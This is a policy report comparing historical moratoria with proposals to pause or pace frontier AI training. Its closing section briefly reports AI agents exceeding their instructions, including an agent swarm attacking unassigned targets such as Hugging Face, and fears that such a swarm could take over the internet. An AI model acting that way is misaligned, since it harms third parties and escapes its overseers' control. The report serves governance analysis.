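Some supporters of these laws wrongly believe that the trails behind ordinary airliners come from a secret spraying program, but the bans also apply to real projects. They have no general exception for research, though a scientist who released a little dust only to measure it could argue that the purpose was not to affect the weather. A company can also avoid a state's ban by moving to another state, just as Make Sunsets avoided Mexico's.

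### Did the rule restrain universities but not start-ups?

It is partly true that universities respect soft rules and start-ups do not. A university needs public money, partners and a good reputation, and an accusation of breaking a UN moratorium threatens all of them. Such an accusation may matter less to investors in a geoengineering company, who already know that many people object to geoengineering.

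Each project's practical needs explain more about whether it went ahead than international rules do. LOHAFEX went ahead despite a rule that fitted it more closely than the one Harvard faced, and the British trials have public funding. Harvard's opponents also did not always rely on the 2010 decision. Harvard depended on a launch company that could refuse, whereas Make Sunsets needed only a weather balloon, some sulfur and a field. If the 2010 decision had been binding, Harvard would have been easier to stop, but the few grams of sulfur Make Sunsets released would still have been hard to detect.

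### Is it a moratorium at all?

Some legal scholars say the text isn't a prohibition, because it uses the word "invites" where governments imposing a ban would write "shall not". On this view, campaigners have presented cautious advice as a prohibition by repeatedly calling it a "moratorium", and the HOME Alliance goes further than the text when it says the moratorium covers "all" approaches without mentioning the exception for research.

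The other side can point out that nearly every government accepted the wording and that they have reaffirmed it three times. The Umweltbundesamt, a government agency, calls it a moratorium, and so did Mexico when it acted against Make Sunsets. This support can make the text politically important without making it law.

The skeptics are right that the decision is not legally binding. The members agreed that large-scale geoengineering should not happen yet, but none of them promised to stop it. The decision is also untested, because no government has tried to cool the planet. A government that did would be bound by older, more general duties, such as assessing environmental effects and not causing serious harm to other countries. A neighboring country whose monsoon failed could invoke those duties, but it would have to show that the particles used for cooling caused the failure.

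## What do other moratoria and treaties show about time limits and enforcement?

Other treaties and moratoria support some of the lessons from whaling, Antarctica and geoengineering and weaken others. A 2022 review of research on treaties found measurable benefits only in trade and finance, and little evidence that penalties help elsewhere. In four other moratoria, an end date alone never decided the outcome. Two halts to biology research ended when rules replaced them. A halt to nuclear tests collapsed when one rival resumed testing. The United States never joined the treaty on deep-sea mining and now offers companies a way to bypass it. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best example of penalties built into a treaty, though funding and substitute chemicals also helped it succeed.

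### Why three cases can mislead

People write about the bans on whaling and Antarctic mining because they lasted and caused famous disputes. Few people study moratoria that governments dropped after a few months, so the well-known cases probably make moratoria look more durable than they are.

The features that might explain success also occur together. The Antarctic mining ban had strict exit rules and no industry to resist it, while the whaling ban had neither advantage. We therefore can't tell from these cases alone how a ban with strict exit rules would fare against an established industry.

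One remedy is to look at many treaties and accept less detail about each. Another is to add cases with features the first three lack, such as short time limits and military rivals. The four moratoria below were also hand-picked, so they can show that a supposed rule has exceptions, but not how often it holds.

### A review of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health law at York University, led the first attempt to combine the statistical research on whether treaties work. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2022. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to his summary on Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to be combined, co-author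 Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The review covered 53 treaties, each with more than two member countries.

The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, pollution and torture. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A high value means the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily that it is large, because a small effect in a very large data set can also score highly.

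Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. Yun reports in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds* that the North American Free Trade Agreement, for example, increased foreign investment and trade between industries. The study found no significant benefit on average from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some treaties were followed by worse outcomes. Child labor, for example, increased after countries joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

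The team also compared four features of treaties: transparency (sharing information), oversight, complaint procedures, and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. They advise governments that new treaties without enforcement, except those on trade and finance, are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort".

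That advice goes further than the evidence. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The finding about enforcement outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties. If those two worked better for some other reason, the finding could easily be wrong.

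Governments accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply, so enforcement clauses may be a sign that governments take a treaty seriously as well as a cause of its success. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement clauses made no difference in trade treaties. This may be because a country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to raise their own tariffs, even if the treaty sets no penalties.

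The researchers did at least plan the comparison in advance. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the features to compare, but counts "naming and shaming" as enforcement. Poirier described enforcement more narrowly, as a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Under that definition, American threats to ban fish from whaling countries would not count, because they came from outside the whaling convention.

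The human rights results are the most open to dispute. Down To Earth describes two studies of the Convention Against Torture. One found less torture a year after governments signed, and the other found more. Repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, in which case the treaty did not cause the abuses. Monitors may also have become better at finding abuses, which would make countries look worse after they joined.

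A finding of no significant effect also does not prove that a treaty failed, especially if the treaty is a ban. Researchers usually compare members with nonmembers, or countries before and after they joined. Neither comparison would reveal much about a ban on something nobody was doing, such as Antarctic mining.

Moratoria that never become law might still change behavior. Studies found that treaties had their largest effects around the time governments signed them, much smaller effects at ratification and none when they took legal force. Hoffman thinks negotiations change behavior by creating new norms. But governments may also sign treaties once they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern.

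Many accounts exaggerate how much the team studied. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, describes the study as an analysis of 250,000 agreements. The team covered 53 treaties, and 250,000 is roughly the number that exist worldwide.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and people around the world feared the radioactive fallout. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing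 for one year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to finish tests before the talks opened on October 31. The American and British halt began that day, on condition that Western monitors detected no Soviet explosions, according to TIME's *Nuclear Tests Stop*. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

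The time limit mattered very little. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt by two months, to December 31, and the Soviet government promised not to test until somebody else did, TIME reported. Two days before the new deadline, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire and that the United States was "free to resume" testing (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). But he promised to give notice before any test, and the country did not test for another twenty months. The Soviet Union also held back, even after France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Fear of being blamed for resuming first deterred both sides after the formal commitment had lapsed.

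Disagreement over verification kept the United States and the Soviet Union from a permanent ban on nuclear tests. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because an underground test can look like an earthquake. For a time the Soviet side demanded a veto over such visits. In the spring of 1960 the two sides came close to a deal that would have banned most tests and put small underground ones under a further moratorium. Then Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, which ended the chance of an agreement that month.

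Military leaders in the United States and the Soviet Union pressed for new tests throughout the moratorium. On September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed with underground tests two weeks later. The Soviet series included about 50 explosions, and a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas, according to TIME's *Decision to Test*. That finding strengthened the case for American tests in the atmosphere, which began in the spring of 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, so the moratorium may have delayed many tests instead of preventing them.

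A rival's move ended the halt in testing, but no treaty was ready to replace it because the governments had failed to agree on inspections. The same disagreement shaped the treaty that the three governments signed in August 1963. American officials had asked for 20 inspections a year and later considered as few as five, while Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would not accept more than three. The treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, and left underground tests legal. Fallout from American and Soviet tests ended, but the two countries continued the arms race with underground tests.

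Voluntary halts do not always collapse so quickly. The United States stopped nuclear testing again in 1992, and by 2003, when Burr and Montford wrote, this halt had lasted almost four times as long as the first. But by 1992 the Cold War was over and American scientists had data from about a thousand tests, so the country had much less to lose by stopping.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, which then copied it. Some worried that such bacteria could escape and spread disease. On July 26, 1974, a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing this episode with later debates about gene editing, describes the first type as adding new genes for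 antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins to self-copying rings of DNA, and the second as joining self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

The letter set no end date for the halt, which was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Berg's group also called for an international conference to work on both. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to lift most of the halt. They proposed replacing it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and they kept the most dangerous work off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the proposals into formal guidelines in 1976.

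Scientists universally observed the halt on recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, though many protested. The halt had no inspectors or penalties, but few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and the wait was only seven months. A replacement rule decided the outcome, and scientists who wanted to resume had good reason to help write it.

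This model has worked less well since. In 2015 scientists again used journal articles and a conference to ask colleagues to hold off on making babies with edited genes. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. By then the tools were cheap and thousands of laboratories had them, so asking colleagues to wait was no longer enough.

A treaty is not necessarily safer than an agreement among scientists. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting. The convention is legally binding but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a huge germ weapons program for years afterward.

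### Virus research, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After an outcry, leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. As with nuclear tests, the halt outlasted its deadline. The researchers waited about a year, until several governments had set conditions for the work.

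The American government imposed its own pause on October 17, 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It also asked researchers who already had such funding to stop voluntarily. The pause had no fixed end date and was to last until the government had weighed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

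Agencies could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and over three years NIH let ten of them continue. NIH also decided which projects the pause covered. In 2016 it concluded that the pause did not apply to a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, to work with partners in Wuhan, China, on combining parts of bat coronaviruses. Critics have attacked that decision since the Covid-19 pandemic. As with Japan's research whaling, much depended on who interpreted the exemption, but here that was the funder, not the party that wanted to do the work.

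The pause ended on December 19, 2017, after 38 months, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky projects before it funded them. Again, a replacement rule decided the outcome. Checking compliance was fairly easy because the government knew whom it was paying, and it could punish researchers by withholding grants. But the pause did not cover privately funded work or foreign work without American money.

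Only a handful of projects went through the new system's special review, and the government's advisers called for a broader one. A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The officials missed the deadline in early September, so the second pause outlasted its planned end, as the flu researchers' pause had.

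### Deep-sea mining

The seabed beyond national waters contains metals such as cobalt, nickel and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining there for its member states. It has issued more than 30 exploration contracts, but no commercial mining had begun by June 2025, according to ASPI. Members are still negotiating the rules for commercial mining, known as the Mining Code.

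Under the treaty system, a member state that plans to sponsor a mining application can demand that the authority finish its rules within two years. If the authority misses that deadline, it must still consider the application and can approve it provisionally. Like a sunset clause, the deadline helps those who want the activity to go ahead, because once it passes, the authority can no longer use unfinished rules as a reason to refuse to consider an application.

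The Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, triggered the rule in 2021. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a code (Singh, Jaeckel and Ardron, 2025, *A Pause or Moratorium for Deep Seabed Mining in the Area?*). The authority's council then said that nobody should mine until the rules were ready. This amounted to a halt in practice, though members had never voted for a moratorium.

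The deadline also mobilized opponents. By August 2024, 32 countries wanted to stop or delay mining, though they were still less than a fifth of the authority's members. Singh and colleagues list 25 that called for a "precautionary pause", six for a moratorium and one, France, for a ban.

The main threat to this halt comes from outside the treaty. The United States never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Within days The Metals Company applied for an American permit, although its subsidiary still held exploration rights from the seabed authority. China objected that the order could violate international legal norms. In January 2026 American regulators finalized a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

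Unfinished rules held back mining within the treaty system, but the United States, which is not a member, gave companies another way to get a permit. The convention bars members from recognizing mining rights acquired outside the system. An American permit would be worth much less if members therefore refused to process or buy the metals, but the convention does not explicitly ban this trade.

| Halt | Planned end | How long it lasted | What decided the outcome |
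|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | One year, then two months more | 34 months | Soviet tests, after talks on inspections failed |
| Recombinant DNA | Once scientists had assessed or contained the hazards | 7 months for most work | Replacement safety rules |
| US funding for virus research | When a new policy was ready | 38 months | Replacement review system |
| Deep-sea mining | Rules due by July 2023 | No formal halt; no commercial mining by June 2025 | Unfinished rules; American permits offer a way around them |

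### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with partial cuts, which members later tightened into a phaseout. Its negotiators faced the risk that if some countries stopped making CFCs, factories would move to countries that had not joined and export from there. The seabed authority has a similar problem.

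Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with nonmembers. Members had to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of nonmembers' products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A nonmember could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits. The protocol allows no reservations.

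The restrictions became more powerful as membership grew. A nonmember can trade with most of the world when few countries belong, but it has almost nobody left to trade with once nearly all the large markets have joined. Every country in the United Nations had joined by 2009. International rules on trade in whale products had a weaker effect because they allow reservations.

Members had to apply the restrictions, whereas American presidents could choose whether to punish whaling countries and usually chose not to. Governments also had a reason to apply the restrictions, which protected their manufacturers from foreign competitors that still used CFCs.

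The Montreal Protocol has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Trade restrictions were only part of the reason. Chemical companies also developed substitutes they could sell at a profit. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the phase-out, and China and India joined only after that. Without the fund, they might have stayed out despite the restrictions, since both had large markets of their own.

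Restrictions on nonmembers do not stop a member from cheating. When a member breaks the rules, the protocol relies first on help and warnings, then on the threat to suspend the member's privileges, which can include trade. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They discovered this from air samples, without inspecting factories, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

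### Which of the earlier lessons hold up?

The history of whaling suggests that a ban without an end date is much safer than one that needs renewal. The nuclear and flu halts weaken that lesson because both outlasted their deadlines, but they did so while each side feared the consequences of being the first to resume. Norway and Japan had no such fear about whaling, and would probably have hunted more if the ban had lapsed. An end date is most dangerous when some members are eager to resume and do not worry about how others will respond.

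The default when a time limit expires also matters. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean for 16 years, starting when the agreement took effect in 2021. After that, the agreement renews every five years unless a party objects, Singh and colleagues explain, so supporters don't have to win renewal votes. But one government can stop the renewal, whereas lifting the Antarctic ban will take wide agreement even after 2048.

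The two biology cases suggest that a review can work if someone has the power to finish it. NIH could issue rules for the researchers it funded without asking other governments, but no member of the whaling commission could settle its review alone. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarizes a 2025 commentary in *Nature* that urges governments to move away from consensus where it blocks progress. This change would help governments write new rules, but it could also make existing bans, including the one on Antarctic mining, easier to lift.

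The deep seabed has faced more pressure for mining than Antarctica, although neither had a mining industry when governments began to write the rules. The absence of an industry therefore cannot be enough to keep pressure low. It may matter more that the seabed authority allows exploration. Companies have spent years and a lot of money looking for metals there, and they want a return. The Antarctic ban forbids the drilling that would give companies a similar stake.

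The geoengineering cases suggest that a halt is easy to keep when a few people control the money or the equipment. The virus funding pause supports this, and so does the DNA halt, since few laboratories had the necessary skills. Nuclear testing is an important exception. Only three governments had to cooperate, but each could resume without permission, and their armed forces thought testing was vital to security.

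The Montreal Protocol offers stronger support for enforcement than the 2022 review does. Its trade restrictions suggest that penalties work best when members must apply them and gain something by doing so. American sanctions over whaling usually met neither condition. The whaling and Antarctic treaties and the law on seabed mining have no comparable way to penalize countries for staying outside them. In seabed mining, permits issued by a nonmember are now the main threat.

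## What pauses on frontier AI have been proposed or tried?

As of December 2026, no law or treaty in force halts or caps the training of frontier AI. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, and the strictest would stop every country from training models as large as some released in 2025. Companies have done much less than these drafts propose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build stronger ones. It can drop both measures at any time. Some critics oppose any slowdown, while others think this one is far too small.

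### How would anyone measure a training run?

Most proposed treaties rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

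Training compute is a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which would be more useful to limit but which nobody can reliably predict before training. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can calculate the amount in advance. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of specialized chips that come from a few manufacturers.

Researchers disagree on where to set the compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed threshold also becomes more permissive over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. One proposed treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and other researchers suggest revising it every couple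 of months.

### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at everything) to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to give written approval for each run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval.

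The ban would apply to training runs above about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above that limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore also caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

Governments would enforce these limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Each country would also update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore break the ban only very slowly, unless they secretly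 linked several clusters together.

Limits on compute alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could match what a run at the upper threshold produces today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Such monitoring is conceivable because the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. They admit that a few people exploring a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

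The agreement would be run by a council whose only members initially would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The veto covers surprise inspections, so either country could keep inspectors out of its own suspicious sites. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would get asylum.

The agreement would have no end date, but members would hold a review conference every three years. The restrictions are meant to last until researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), which could take decades.

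A country could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still act against it, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

Much of this has precedents in arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has unlimited duration and lets members withdraw over extraordinary events on 90 days' notice. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in 1922 the naval powers agreed to scrap warships they had already built. But Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for making a country surrender equipment as it leaves. They also point out that governments can agree to such terms without the terms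 working. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

The draft may already be out of date. It mainly controls training, and its drafters warned that once a model could do a large share of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. They called for an early halt partly to avoid needing such controls. Less than a year later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI's ability to build its successors had become the main reason for faster progress.

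### Supervised training

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause the work if it judged the risks unacceptable.

Making a pause depend on test results would interfere less with research than a ban, but the tests are not very good. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

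The effect of an unclear result would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. If the institutes had to prove that a model was dangerous, the work would continue. Other researchers in the review want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", in which case it would stop.

### From an open letter to company pledges

The first well-known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. No lab is known to have paused because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium.

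Some companies then promised to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. That December, OpenAI said it would stop developing any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards.

Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026, and its policy no longer commits the company to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That argument is serious, but it was just as true when the company made the promise in 2023. The old commitment is not known to have stopped a training run in the roughly two and a half years it applied.

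In July 2026 employees of the leading labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Its 1,386 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

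According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics responded to the statement by accusing the signatories of being naive about China and of seeking rules that would favor their own companies. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The statement partly answers this question by saying that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

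Around the beginning of September, Anthropic paused part of its own training after a series of incidents in which AI agents went far beyond their instructions. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look the most safety-conscious, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

### Amodei's speed limit

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

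He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Researchers could learn little about how a dangerous AI might behave from the weak models of that time, but they can learn a lot from current ones. An extra year or two, he wrote, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

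On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the most novel part is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Government or licensed testers could also block a model's training or release, and the law would stop companies from raising capabilities past set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

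Amodei still says that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He calls his plan "pacing", but it would require a company that reached one of the thresholds to stop until its safety work caught up, which could amount to a pause of any length.

| Proposal | What it would stop | How long | Who decides | How others would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | The labs, or governments if the labs refused | No method given |
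| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; some research | No end date | A council led by the United States and China | Chip tracking, inspectors, intelligence services |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Large training runs with unacceptable risks | While the risks remain unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much stronger new model to build the next; progress without matching safety gains | 60 to 90 days for the wait; otherwise until safety catches up | Lawmakers, then government or licensed testers | Tests, audits, evaluators inside the companies |

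Anthropic has put a weaker version into practice. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. It has delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It is also withholding new frontier models from general release until it gets better at detecting misuse.

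*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wants the time to improve alignment and protect its models from theft, and it is moving more than 100 technical employees to such projects. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says that six weeks is a lot when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news.

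### The case against slowing down

The Trump administration has shown little interest in a slower pace. Parekh reports that the heads of several rival companies backed Amodei's first essay within hours, but that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dissented and Washington called it a hoax. On September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

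Competition with China is the strongest argument against a pause, and even advocates of a halt accept part of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A longer American pause would therefore give up the lead unless China cooperated.

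China has its own reasons for distrust. Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping export controls on advanced chips, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. To a Chinese official, that can sound like an invitation to slow down and stay behind. The draft by Scher and colleagues offers China an equal veto, which is fairer to China but harder for Washington to accept, because the United States would give up its lead. On a much smaller scale, Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

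Other critics of the slowdown calls, including Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, worry about who would gain power. If the leading labs help decide how fast everyone may move, they could protect their own position. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would spare smaller firms most of the paperwork, but it could still slow a challenger just as that company caught up.

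Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the desire for a slower pace may be sincere, but that a slower pace would also suit the leading labs strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) criticizes Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about voluntary evaluation, but the law Amodei proposed two months later would let testers block a model.

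Some also doubt whether pacing can work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a full pause would probably be a blunder because progress might resume later in worse circumstances. Leicht finds pacing more attractive but says that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. This again raises the problem of predicting a model's capabilities before training it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

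### The case that it is far too little

A waiting period may delay AI progress less than expected. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put Amodei's proposal into a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

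Any such forecast is very uncertain, and this one covers only the wait. The capability thresholds in Amodei's plan could delay a model for much longer. But if the estimate is roughly right, the wait alone would provide about four months, while Amodei hoped for at least a year.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström and others find the slowdown far too small. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

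The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that a year or two would help a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time, however well lawmakers design it.

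### What is binding in December 2026?

No government has adopted either draft treaty, and Amodei's outline is not yet law. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the September accord creates no legally binding rules. Anthropic's waiting period and training delay bind only Anthropic, for as long as it chooses.

Some binding laws use compute thresholds to decide which companies have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", so its developer must assess and reduce the dangers. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws let a company train a model of any size. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further, but the governor vetoed it in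 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

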